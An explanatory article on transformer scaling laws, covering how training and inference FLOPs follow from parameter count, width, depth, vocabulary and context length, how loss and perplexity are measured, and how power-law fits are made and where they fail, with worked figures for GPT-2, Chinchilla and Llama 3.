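# Scaling laws for transformer compute: how FLOPs grow with sequence length, width and parameter count, and what loss fits can forecast

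## Compute, parameters, tokens and loss

In machine learning, a scaling law relates a neural network's size, the amount of text it learns from and the computation it uses to one another or to the network's performance. Researchers use the term in two senses for transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models. The first is a formula for calculating how many operations a model performs on each piece of text from the model's dimensions. The second is a curve fitted to measurements of how well many trained models of different sizes predict unseen text. AI companies use both to plan training runs, and forecasters use both to guess at the abilities of future models.

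### Operations and speed

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOPs is the plural, while FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, puts the training of its base translation model at 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs and that of a bigger one at 2.3 × 10¹⁹. Both models trained on one machine with eight graphics chips, the base model for 12 hours and the bigger one for three and a half days. Dividing either count by its training time gives about 7.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, so the bigger model took seven times as long because it needed seven times the operations.

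*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 OpenAI paper by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, gives compute in PF-days, a common unit. A PF-day is the number of operations a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs in a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. It measures operations rather than time, much as a kilowatt-hour measures energy. Training the bigger translation model took about a quarter of a PF-day.

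Almost all of a transformer's FLOPs come from multiplying vectors (lists of numbers) by matrices (tables of numbers). The basic step is the dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, counts 2P FLOPs for lists of length P, from P multiplications and P additions (strictly P − 1). Multiplying a vector by a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix therefore takes two million FLOPs, two for every number in the matrix.

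### One token's path through a transformer

Language models work on tokens, which are pieces of text drawn from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) compares ways of splitting text into tokens, using the sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie." The sentence has 36 tokens if each character is a token and 7 if each word is. Character tokens make sequences very long, while a vocabulary of whole words has to be very large and still has no entries for new words. Current models use single tokens for common words and build other words from fragments such as "ing" or "cious". Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 entries in their experiments.

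A decoder-only transformer, the design of OpenAI's GPT series, takes a sequence of tokens and outputs the probability that each entry in its vocabulary comes next. The example below follows the token "like" through the largest version of GPT-2 (2019) when the text so far is "I really like", with each word a single token.

**Embedding.** The model stores one vector for each entry in the vocabulary. It looks up the vector for "like", a list of 1,600 numbers in GPT-2, and adds another vector that encodes the word's position, third in the sequence. Without this second vector, the model would have no information about word order. The length of the vector is the model's width, d, and is the same in every layer.

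**Attention** is the only place where information moves between tokens. Three matrices turn the vector for "like" into three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The tokens "I" and "really" also have keys and values. The model takes the dot product of the query for "like" with each key to score how much that token matters for the prediction. It divides the scores by the square root of the number of entries in the key to keep them from growing too large, then applies the softmax function to turn them into positive weights that add up to one. It uses those weights to average the values. A fourth matrix, the output projection, mixes the result, and the model adds it to the input vector.

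A mask stops each token from attending to later ones, because otherwise the model could copy the next token during training instead of predicting it. Each layer runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads, on shorter vectors. The base model of Vaswani and colleagues had a width of 512 and eight heads of 64 dimensions each, so the heads together took about as much compute as one full-width head. The context length, T, is the number of tokens in the sequence that attention works over. Each token needs a score against every token before it, so the compute for these scores grows with the square of T.

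The **feed-forward block** processes each token's vector separately. One matrix expands the vector, usually to four times its width d (from 512 to 2,048 numbers in the 2017 model), a simple non-linear function transforms each entry, and a second matrix brings the vector back to width d. The model again adds the block's input to the result.

Each layer consists of attention and a feed-forward block. The number of layers is the depth, ℓ. In GPT-2, the vector for "like" passes through 48 layers, each with its own matrices.

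The **unembedding** matrix turns the final vector into one score for each of the 50,257 vocabulary entries, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A well-trained model should give "chocolate" a fairly high probability.

The numbers in all these matrices are the model's parameters, which training adjusts, and N is how many there are. Papers differ on whether N includes the embeddings. Kaplan and colleagues left them out because doing so gave cleaner trends. The choice hardly matters for the largest GPT-2, whose embedding table has about 80 million parameters against about 1.5 billion elsewhere. But in one of the smallest models in the same experiments, with two layers and a width of 128, the table has 6.4 million parameters and the rest of the model only 0.4 million. Many small models can be trained with little compute, so fitted curves often rely on the models for which the choice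 matters most.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many parallel feed-forward blocks, called "experts", and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them, typically two. The parameters a token passes through are its active parameters, and the number of FLOPs per token depends far more on them than on the total parameter count.

D is the number of training tokens, counting repeats, and C is the training compute, measured as the total FLOPs of the run. For a dense model (one without experts) with a short context, C is roughly 6ND.

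### Loss and perplexity

Cross-entropy loss is the standard measure of how well a model predicts tokens during training. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over all the tokens. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose the model gives 0.10 to "really" after "I", 0.50 to "like" after "I really", and 0.25 to "chocolate" after "I really like". The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 1.39, and their average, the loss, is 1.46.

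A lower loss is better, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Doubling the probability of the right token always lowers that token's loss by 0.69, whether the probability rises from 0.25 to 0.50 or from 0.001 to 0.002. Confident mistakes produce large losses. If the model had given "chocolate" a probability of 0.001, the loss on that token would have been 6.9.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. In the example it is 4.3. A model that gave every correct token a probability of exactly 0.25 would have a perplexity of 4, which is why people describe perplexity as the number of options the model is effectively choosing among. Raschka advises treating that description only as an intuition, since uncertainty varies a great deal from one token to the next. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,257 would have a perplexity of 50,257 and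 a loss of 10.8. Some authors call the loss "log-perplexity".

Frontier companies rarely publish these figures. OpenAI did so in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which its chief scientist proposed the measure as a common yardstick for the industry. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on the company's main test set, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a more recent model about 0.76. These losses correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

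A loss is hard to interpret without knowing the test set. OpenAI tested its models on its own source code, and a model that predicts code well may do worse on medical text or conversation. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, matters just as much. With longer tokens, the model makes fewer but harder predictions, so the average loss per token changes even if the model understands the text equally well. When tokenizers differ, Raschka suggests dividing the total loss by the number of bytes or characters instead. This problem may affect even OpenAI's own series. The company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published numbers correct for the switch, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out. The same post makes the more basic objection that perplexity covers only pretraining,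 the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses post-training, the later stages that shape its behaviour and skills.

### Power laws

Suppose a researcher trains models of several sizes and plots their losses. The shape that keeps turning up is a power law:

L = E + A / X^α

X is whichever quantity the researcher is increasing, whether parameters, training tokens or compute. A and α are constants estimated from the data. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large X becomes because text is not fully predictable. For example, many words could follow "I really like", and no amount of training will reveal which one a particular writer chose.

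In a power law, multiplying X by a fixed factor always multiplies the excess loss, L − E, by a fixed factor too. For example, if α = 0.3 and E = 1.5 (illustrative values) and the excess is 1 at a billion parameters, increasing the parameters tenfold cuts the excess to 10^−0.3, or about half.

| Parameters | Excess loss (L − E) | Loss (L) | log₁₀ of parameters | log₁₀ of excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
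| 10⁹ | 1.00 | 2.50 | 9 | 0 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.50 | 2.00 | 10 | −0.3 |
| 10¹¹ | 0.25 | 1.75 | 11 | −0.6 |
| 10¹² | 0.13 | 1.63 | 12 | −0.9 |

The last two columns show why the plot is a straight line on log-log axes, where each step along an axis stands for a multiplication. Each step of 1 to the right goes with a step of 0.3 down. The line's equation is log(L − E) = log A − α log X, with slope −α. In the third column, the first tenfold increase in parameters lowered the loss by half a point. The third lowered it by only an eighth of a point, although it added a hundred times as many parameters as the first. Exponents in language-model experiments are often small, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, so huge increases in compute can yield only modest drops in loss.

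The line is straight only after subtracting E, which researchers cannot observe and must estimate together with A and α from models whose losses are all above it. Over a limited range, a curve with a floor and a curve without one can look similar. Kaplan and colleagues used formulas with no floor and saw no bend in their data, although they added that the trend must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

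### Operation counts and fitted laws

That 2020 paper contains both kinds of scaling law. Before presenting their fitted curves, Kaplan and colleagues list the FLOPs per token for each part of a transformer. This operation count follows from the model's dimensions, with nothing fitted, so it holds for a model of any size, including one that has not been built. It is exact except for the terms they state they left out, which can be added back if needed. These are biases, non-linear functions and layer normalisation (a rescaling of the vectors inside each layer that takes little compute). Their training totals also omit the embeddings and the part of attention that depends on context length, which was small for most of the models they studied.

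To fit a scaling law, a researcher picks a formula, usually a power law, and searches for the constants that bring its predictions closest to the measured losses. The researcher also has to choose how to measure closeness. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes two common options, the squared error and the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so that one odd training run has less influence on the curve. The constants describe the models used in the fit. In the 2020 experiments, these ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, excluding embeddings, and were trained on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. That range is wide, but its upper end is small by 2026 standards.

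Both kinds of law use the variable C, for compute. When researchers plot loss against C, they normally calculate C from an operation count, so anything the count omits is also missing from the fit.

A fitted scaling law may not hold beyond the range of measurements used to fit it. With too little data, a model does little better than guessing, and with a great deal, its loss levels off near a floor. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that the power law describes the range between these extremes. A change of data or training method can alter both the slope and the floor.

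Extending a straight line through past losses can give a poor forecast, and OpenAI's published losses are an example. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluation group METR, plots them against release dates. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. At that rate, a drop from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years. From February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. This change does not refute any fitted scaling law, because the earlier line was a trend over time and not a law in N, D or C. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the bend may be a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but does not rule it out, because the test set is small. Still, a forecaster who extended the earlier line at the end of 2025 would have been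 wrong within months, despite having more than three years of data.

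## How width, depth and parameter count set the cost per token

Every token's vector passes through the same series of matrices, whose sizes determine how many multiplications and additions the token requires. As a rule of thumb, a forward pass, in which the model only makes its predictions, takes about 2N FLOPs per token, where N is the number of parameters, and training takes about 6N.

### Two FLOPs forward, four backward

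In a forward pass, each weight (a single number in a matrix) costs two FLOPs per token, one multiplication and one addition.

In training, a backward pass follows, which calculates each weight's gradient, or how much a small change in that weight would raise or lower the loss. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first. Suppose a matrix W turned an input vector x into an output y = Wx, and the program has already calculated g, the gradient of the loss with respect to y.

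The program first computes the gradient for each weight, which is gᵢxⱼ for the weight in row i and column j. This takes one multiplication, plus one addition to combine the result with those of the other tokens in the batch, for a total of two FLOPs per weight.

It also needs the gradient for the input x, because x was the output of an earlier step whose weights need adjusting too. This gradient is Wᵀg, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Computing it means multiplying by a matrix the same size as W, which takes another two FLOPs per weight.

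The backward pass thus uses four FLOPs per weight per token, twice as many as the forward pass, so the two together use six. *How To Scale Your Model* derives the same result for whole batches. Multiplying six FLOPs by N parameters and D training tokens gives the training compute, C ≈ 6ND.

LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, skips part of this work. It freezes the weights of a finished model and trains small extra matrices alongside them. The program no longer computes gradients for the frozen weights, but it still has to carry the input gradients back through them. That leaves four of the six FLOPs, or 67%. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* gives the same share of full fine-tuning compute.

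Updating the weights also takes some arithmetic, but only once per batch. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports batches of 16 million tokens for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, so the update adds very little arithmetic per token.

The estimated number of operations doesn't depend on the hardware or on the tokens being text. *OCCAM* (2026), a paper on models of single-cell biology, uses the same convention and notes that adding GPUs can change the training time but not the estimate.

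### The weights in one layer

Attention uses four matrices, for the queries, keys, values and output projection. In the classic design each is d × d, so attention has 4d² weights regardless of how many heads it is split into. The feed-forward block has an inner width of 4d, so its two matrices have 4d² weights each. This gives 8d² weights for the block and 12d² for the whole layer.

A model with ℓ layers and width d has N ≈ 12ℓd² parameters, the formula Kaplan and colleagues use. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and a width of 1,600, so the formula gives 12 × 48 × 1,600², or about 1.47 billion parameters.

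Many newer models use a gated feed-forward block, which has two expanding matrices instead of one. The model multiplies their outputs entry by entry, and a third matrix shrinks the result back to width d. With an inner width of 4d, the block has 12d² weights and the whole layer has 16d².

| Part of the layer | Weights | Forward FLOPs per token | Training FLOPs per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value matrices | 3d² | 6d² | 18d² |
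| Output projection | d² | 2d² | 6d² |
| Classic feed-forward block | 8d² | 16d² | 48d² |
| **Classic layer, total** | **12d²** | **24d²** | **72d²** |
| Gated feed-forward block, inner width 4d | 12d² | 24d² | 72d² |
| **Gated layer, total** | **16d²** | **32d²** | **96d²** |

Designers can also narrow the gated block to keep its size down. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025) sets the inner width to 8/3 of d, so the block's three matrices have 8d² weights in total, the same as the classic block.

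Attention layers have also become smaller through grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head, mainly to save memory when the model generates text. The query and output matrices keep their 2d² weights, while the key and value matrices shrink in proportion to their number of heads. The model in *NITP* (2026), a paper on a new training objective, has eight query heads but four key and four value heads, so its attention matrices have 3d² weights instead of 4d².

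In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some of the weights, so N in the rules 2N and 6N must count active parameters rather than all parameters. Suppose a layer has ordinary attention and eight gated experts of inner width 4d, and each token goes through two of the experts. The layer stores 4d² + 8 × 12d² = 100d² weights, but each token uses only 4d² + 2 × 12d² = 28d² of them. Training this layer therefore takes 6 × 28d² = 168d² FLOPs per token, plus a little for routing.

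### The vocabulary matrix and the meaning of N

The unembedding matrix follows the last layer and has one row of d weights for each of the V vocabulary entries. Multiplying by it takes 2Vd FLOPs per token in a forward pass and 6Vd in training. The input embedding table can be just as large, but using it takes no multiplication because the model only looks up one row per token. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), which compares transformers with a rival design, and *NITP* both count the look-up as zero FLOPs.

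The unembedding matrix has Vd parameters and the layers of a classic model have 12ℓd², a ratio of V/(12ℓd), so the matrix matters most in shallow, narrow models with large vocabularies. Kaplan and colleagues leave it out of their total, N, so 6N covers only about 6% of the FLOPs that the matrices need in their model with two layers and a width of 128. The omission confused at least one reader in the forum thread *Understanding FLOPs-per-token estimates from OpenAI's scaling laws*.

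Models in practical use can have the same problem. Google's *Introducing Gemma 3 270M* lists 170 million embedding parameters and only 100 million in the transformer layers for this model, which is designed for phones and similar devices. The embedding share is so large because the vocabulary has 256,000 entries. Small models often use a single matrix for both the look-up and the final scores. If Gemma 3 270M does, that matrix accounts for about 63% of the 2N FLOPs per token.

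The error in the 2N estimate shrinks as models grow. Busbridge and colleagues compared 2N, where N excludes embeddings, with a full FLOP count for models with a vocabulary of 32,168 and a context of 4,096 tokens. At 103 million parameters, 2N was 40% too low. The unembedding matrix accounted for about half of that gap, and the attention scores, whose FLOPs depend on context length, accounted for nearly all the rest. At 12.6 billion parameters, 2N was 7% too low, and the unembedding matrix's share of the full count had fallen from 19% to about 1%.

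The most convenient N for counting operations includes the unembedding matrix but not the embedding look-up table. Porian and colleagues (2024) use this definition in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* and note that, with it, attention is the only significant source of error in 6ND.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022), the DeepMind paper that introduced Chinchilla, includes all embeddings in the parameter count N. Hoffmann and colleagues compared 6ND with an itemised FLOP count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The itemised count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND, and they concluded that the difference did not matter for their analysis.

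That agreement looks better than it should. The published list of operations includes the unembedding matrix and counts the embedding look-up as a full matrix multiplication. But if the context was 2,048 tokens, the published ratios can be reproduced only by leaving out both terms. Including the unembedding matrix raises the ratio for the smallest model from 1.03 to about 1.3. The published ratio is close to 1 because two errors roughly cancel. The embeddings inflate N by about as much as the attention scores inflate the real count.

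The parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper are uncertain. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, recalculated N for all 50 models from their published dimensions, using 4d² attention weights per layer, the classic feed-forward block and one embedding matrix. None of the results matched the published counts, and the gap averaged 7.4% and reached 15.2%. Using 5d² for attention instead reproduced 44 of the 50 counts, which suggests that the original count included a fifth attention matrix. The choice barely affected Chinchilla's main conclusions, but two values of N are directly comparable only if both include the same matrices.

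### Llama 3 405B from its dimensions

Meta published all the dimensions needed to repeat the calculation for Llama 3 405B, a dense model with gated feed-forward blocks and grouped-query attention. It has a width of 16,384, 126 layers, a feed-forward inner width of 53,248 and a vocabulary of 128,000. It has 128 query heads, so each head has 16,384 / 128 = 128 dimensions. It has eight key heads and eight value heads, so the keys and values are each 8 × 128 = 1,024 numbers long.

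| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Query and output matrices | 2 × 16,384 × 16,384 | 0.537 billion |
| Key and value matrices | 2 × 16,384 × 1,024 | 0.034 billion |
| Gated feed-forward block | 3 × 16,384 × 53,248 | 2.617 billion |
| **One layer** | | **3.188 billion** |
| All layers | 126 × 3.188 billion | 401.6 billion |
| Embedding and unembedding | 2 × 128,000 × 16,384 | 4.2 billion |
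| **Whole model** | | **405.8 billion** |

The model was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate of 6 × 405.8 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens is 3.80 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, matching the 3.8 × 10²⁵ in Meta's paper. Excluding the look-up table, which needs no arithmetic, lowers the estimate only to 3.78 × 10²⁵. The full total is about 440,000 PF-days, or 1.6 million times the compute of the larger translation model from 2017.

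The match confirms that the dimensions, the parameter count and the total are consistent with each other. Meta probably calculated its total with the same rule, so the match is not an independent check of that total.

NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.utils.flops_formulas* (2025) has a more detailed formula for the Llama 3 family, with separate terms for grouped-query attention, the feed-forward block, the vocabulary and the context. Without the context term, the formula also gives 3.78 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. That term adds about 4% at 8,192 tokens, the context length Meta used for most of the training.

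### The operations that the count leaves out

The 2N rule also omits several small operations that involve no weight matrix. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* counts three FLOPs per vector entry for normalisation, one per entry for adding a block's input to its output, and about five per attention score for softmax.

In one layer of Llama 3 405B, the two normalisations and two additions take about 131,000 FLOPs per token. The non-linear function and the entry-by-entry multiplication in the feed-forward block add about 106,000. Softmax adds the most, at 2.6 million, with 128 heads each scoring an average of about 4,096 earlier tokens. Multiplying by the layer's weight matrices takes 6.4 billion, so all these smaller operations together add less than 0.05%.

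Small operations make up a larger share of the FLOPs in narrower models, because the FLOPs for most of them grow only with d, while those for matrix multiplications grow with d². *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) examined one layer of BERT-large, an older transformer with a width of 1,024. Matrix multiplications made up 99.80% of the FLOPs, normalisation and softmax 0.17%, and the remaining entry-by-entry operations 0.03%.

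The same matrix multiplications took only 61% of the running time, and the operations that made up 0.2% of the FLOPs took the other 39%. The chips spent much of that time moving numbers to and from memory, which an operation count does not measure. It is therefore safe to leave out those small operations when estimating C, but not when estimating how long a run will take.

### Doubling the width or the depth

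Compute per token grows with the parameter count, N ≈ 12ℓd². Doubling the depth ℓ doubles N, and doubling the width d quadruples it if the feed-forward block widens in proportion. If depth grows in proportion to width, N grows as d³, so doubling both multiplies it by eight. A gated layer has 16d² weights instead of 12d², but N scales the same way.

With a fixed amount of training data, compute grows in proportion to N. But developers often train larger models on more data. If they keep a fixed ratio, such as 20 tokens per parameter, then D = 20N and C = 6N × 20N = 120N². Compute then grows as the square of N, which is the sixth power of width if depth grows in proportion to width.

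| Change to the model | Parameters (N) | Compute, same data | Compute, data in proportion to N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the depth | × 2 | × 2 | × 4 |
| Double the width | × 4 | × 4 | × 16 |
| Double both | × 8 | × 8 | × 64 |

Training a model of GPT-2's shape on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Doubling both dimensions, to 96 layers and a width of 3,200, gives 11.8 billion parameters and raises training compute to 1.7 × 10²² FLOPs. Compute grows as the sixth power of width when depth grows in proportion, so ten times the compute is enough to train a model 3.2 times as large, which is only 47% wider and 47% deeper.

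Transformers with very different shapes can use similar amounts of compute per token. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288. Its layers have 1.32 billion parameters, compared with 1.47 billion in the 48 layers of GPT-2. These counts are no reason to prefer either shape, because they don't measure loss.

The Llama 3 family comes close to the cubic pattern. All the figures below follow from the dimensions in Meta's paper.

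| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| Layers | 32 | 80 | 126 |
| Weights per layer | 13d² | 12.75d² | 11.9d² |
| Parameters in all layers | 7.0 billion | 68.5 billion | 401.6 billion |
| With the unembedding matrix | 7.5 billion | 69.5 billion | 403.7 billion |
| With both vocabulary matrices | 8.0 billion | 70.5 billion | 405.8 billion |

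From the smallest model to the largest, the width grows fourfold and the depth almost fourfold. The cubic rule predicts 64 times as many parameters in the layers. The actual factor is 58, mainly because the largest model has a relatively narrow feed-forward block and fewer key and value heads for its size. Meta trained each model on about 15 trillion tokens, so training compute rose roughly 50-fold, in line with total N. If the data had also grown in proportion to N, compute would have risen about 2,500-fold.

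Busbridge and colleagues kept the ratio of width to depth fixed at 128 in all their models. Doubling the depth from 8 to 16 layers and the width from 1,024 to 2,048 raised N from 103 million to 810 million, a factor of 7.9. Doubling both again raised N to 6.48 billion, a factor of 8.0. Total FLOPs per token rose more slowly, by factors of 5.9 and 7.1, because each step only doubled the FLOPs for the unembedding matrix and quadrupled those for the attention scores.

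## How sequence length adds to the cost

The rules 2N and 6N count only multiplications by weight matrices. Attention also multiplies the vectors of different tokens with one another. These operations use no weights, and their number grows with the context length T. For Llama 3 405B, they add 4% to the FLOPs at 8,192 tokens and about 67% at 131,072, the longest context Meta trained it on. For the much narrower Llama 3 8B, they more than triple the total at that length.

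### Deriving the attention term

In each layer, the model computes the dot product of a token's query with each of T keys. The heads split the width d, so the dot products with one key take 2d FLOPs across all heads, and those with T keys take 2Td. Multiplying the T value vectors by their weights and adding the results takes another 2Td. In a forward pass, these two steps therefore take 4Td FLOPs per token in each layer.

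As with weight matrices, the backward pass needs twice as many FLOPs, or 8Td. Here both factors are vectors that earlier weights produced, so both need gradients. With ℓ layers, the total for training is:

attention FLOPs per token = 12ℓTd

Strictly, d here is the number of query heads times the size of each head, which usually equals the model's width, but not always. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with a width of 5,120 and 48 query heads of 128 dimensions each, or 6,144 in total, so using the width would make the term 17% too low. Grouped-query attention does not shrink the term, because each query head still computes a score for every key.

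The causal mask, which hides later tokens, can halve the term because the average token then has only about T/2 keys to score. *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on a code model of the same name, derives the resulting count of 6ℓTd. Software reaches this lower count only if it skips the masked pairs, whereas a simple program calculates all T² scores and discards half of them.

FlashAttention, a widely used method for computing attention, is faster than a simple program because it moves far less data, but it does not reduce the FLOPs. A simple program writes the whole T × T table of scores to the chip's main memory and reads it back. FlashAttention works through the keys and values in blocks and keeps only a running maximum, a running sum and a partial output, so it never holds the full table in memory. How To Scale Your Model notes that the total FLOPs stay quadratic. Training takes slightly more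 arithmetic with FlashAttention, because the backward pass recalculates the scores instead of loading them, which raises the full count from 12Td to 14Td per layer.

### Quadratic per sequence, linear per token

Attention takes 12ℓTd FLOPs per token, which is linear in the sequence length T, so a sequence of T tokens takes 12ℓT²d. The rest of the model's FLOPs per token do not depend on T. The common claim that a transformer's compute is quadratic in sequence length is therefore true only of attention within one sequence.

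Developers plan a training run around a number of tokens, D, rather than a number of sequences. If they double T, attention within each sequence takes four times as many FLOPs, but the same D tokens fill only half as many sequences. Total attention FLOPs therefore double. With causal counting, training compute is:

C ≈ 6ND + 6ℓTdD = 6ND × (1 + ℓTd/N)

At longer contexts, the 6ND estimate of training FLOPs needs a correction factor. For Llama 3 405B, lengthening each sequence from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens, a factor of 16, multiplies the attention FLOPs per sequence by 256 and the total FLOPs per sequence by about 26. FLOPs per token rise by a factor of only 1.6.

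Substituting the number of weights per layer for N gives the size of the correction. Including the vocabulary matrix, which this table leaves out, would make the correction slightly smaller.

| Attention FLOPs ÷ weight FLOPs | Classic layer (12d² weights) | Gated layer (16d² weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Full count | T/6d | T/8d |
| Causal count | T/12d | T/16d |

The crossover length is the value of T at which the ratio is 1, meaning attention takes as many FLOPs as all the weights together. For a gated model with a width of 8,192, it is about 65,000 tokens with the full count and 131,000 with the causal count. At a given sequence length, attention takes a smaller share of the FLOPs in a wide model than in a narrow one, regardless of the number of layers, which cancels out of the ratio.

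The actual dimensions of the Llama 3 models give the following additions to 6N, with causal counting and an N that includes the unembedding matrix but not the look-up table:

| Context length | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | 14% | 7.7% | 4.2% |
| 32,768 tokens | 57% | 31% | 17% |
| 131,072 tokens | 229% | 124% | 67% |
| Crossover length | 57,000 tokens | 106,000 tokens | 196,000 tokens |

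The correction matters for fitted scaling laws because researchers fit them largely to small, narrow models. Porian and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, list an effective size for each of their models that includes attention. Their figures match the causal count for sequences of 2,048 tokens. Attention adds 11% for a model with 5 million parameters, 21% for one with 37 million and 10% for one with 902 million. The increase is largest for the mid-sized model because the vocabulary matrix accounts for most of the FLOPs in the smallest models, while the greater width of the largest ones reduces attention's share. *ForgeTrain* (2026), a paper on AI-written training software, finds that attention scores and averages make up 18.8% of all FLOPs in a model with 0.5 billion parameters at 4,096 tokens, which adds 23% to the FLOPs for everything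 else.

Rules of thumb for attention's share of total FLOPs can mislead. MaxText's *Performance metrics*, the documentation for a Google training library, puts that share at around 10% for 8,000 tokens and possibly around 90% for 128,000, depending on the model. The two figures cannot describe the same model. If the share is 10% at 8,000 tokens, attention takes one ninth as many FLOPs as the rest of the model. That ratio grows in proportion to sequence length, so at 128,000 tokens it is 16 times larger, or about 1.8, which gives attention a share of 64%.

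### Why published formulas disagree

The formulas differ mainly in whether they account for the causal mask, whether they count repeated work and whether they include an attention term.

Kaplan and colleagues give the attention term for a forward pass as 2ℓTd, half of the full 4ℓTd. They do not explain the halving, but it matches the count for causal attention. Their training estimate omits the term, which they describe as relatively small for any width above T/12. That threshold is too low, since at that width the attention term is as large as the weight term. With their context of 1,024 tokens, the threshold is a width of about 85. At a width of 128, attention adds 67% to the FLOPs of the layers, while at GPT-2's width of 1,600 it adds 5%.

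*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) uses the full count and includes recomputation. To save memory, the software discards intermediate results and runs each layer's forward pass again during the backward pass. The layers then need the equivalent of four forward passes instead of three, so the attention term is 16ℓTd and the weights of a classic layer take 96d² FLOPs per token instead of 72d². The chips do perform this extra work, but it depends on the available memory, not on the model's dimensions.

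Google's formula for its 2022 model PaLM is 6N + 12ℓTd, which doesn't halve the attention term for causal masking or include recomputation. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) applies it to a model with 18.4 billion parameters, 40 layers and a width of 6,144. At a sequence length of 2,048 tokens, attention adds 5.5% to the 6N term. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for training and inference systems, uses the same attention term but excludes embedding parameters from N. The appendix to the Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, also counts every pair of tokens, and adds three FLOPs per attention score for softmax. MaxText used the full count until its developers switched to the causal one.

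| Formula | Attention FLOPs per token in training | Llama 3 8B at 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, training estimate | none | 0 |
| CWM, current MaxText | 6ℓTd | 6.4 billion |
| PaLM, CCL-Bench | 12ℓTd | 12.9 billion |
| Chinchilla | 12ℓTd plus softmax | 13.0 billion |
| Megatron-LM with recomputation | 16ℓTd | 17.2 billion |

The weights of Llama 3 8B take another 45 billion FLOPs per token. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) applies the full count to a model with the same dimensions and gets a total of 57.9 billion, while the causal count gives 51.5 billion. A team using the full count would therefore report 12.5% more FLOP/s than one using the causal count for the same model running at the same speed on the same chips. MaxText's documentation warns against comparing such figures without checking the convention. The causal count is better for estimating C, because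 the other half of the scores has no effect on the output.

### Packing, and why long context comes late

To fill a window of exactly T tokens, developers usually join several short documents or cut a slice from a long one. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), a paper on the notation in pretraining text, points out that the attention mask often does not separate the documents, so a token can attend to unrelated text before it. DeepSeek-V3 was trained without this separation. Meta's Llama 3 team found that separating documents had "limited impact" in ordinary pretraining but mattered in training on very long sequences.

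If the mask separates documents and the software skips the masked pairs, T in the attention term is no longer the window length. A document of s tokens has s² pairs, so T becomes the sum of the squared document lengths divided by the sum of the lengths. For example, if a window of 8,192 tokens holds one document of 4,096 tokens and four of 1,024, T is (4,096² + 4 × 1,024²) / 8,192 = 2,560, and attention takes less than a third of the FLOPs calculated from the window length. The average document length, 1,638, would be too low because the long document contributes most of the pairs.

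According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta left long sequences until the end of Llama 3 405B's pre-training because attention compute grows quadratically with sequence length. After the main stage at 8,192 tokens, Meta raised the length to 131,072 in six stages, using about 800 billion more training tokens. It moved to the next length only when the model's scores on short texts had fully recovered and the model could find every planted fact in a text of the current length.

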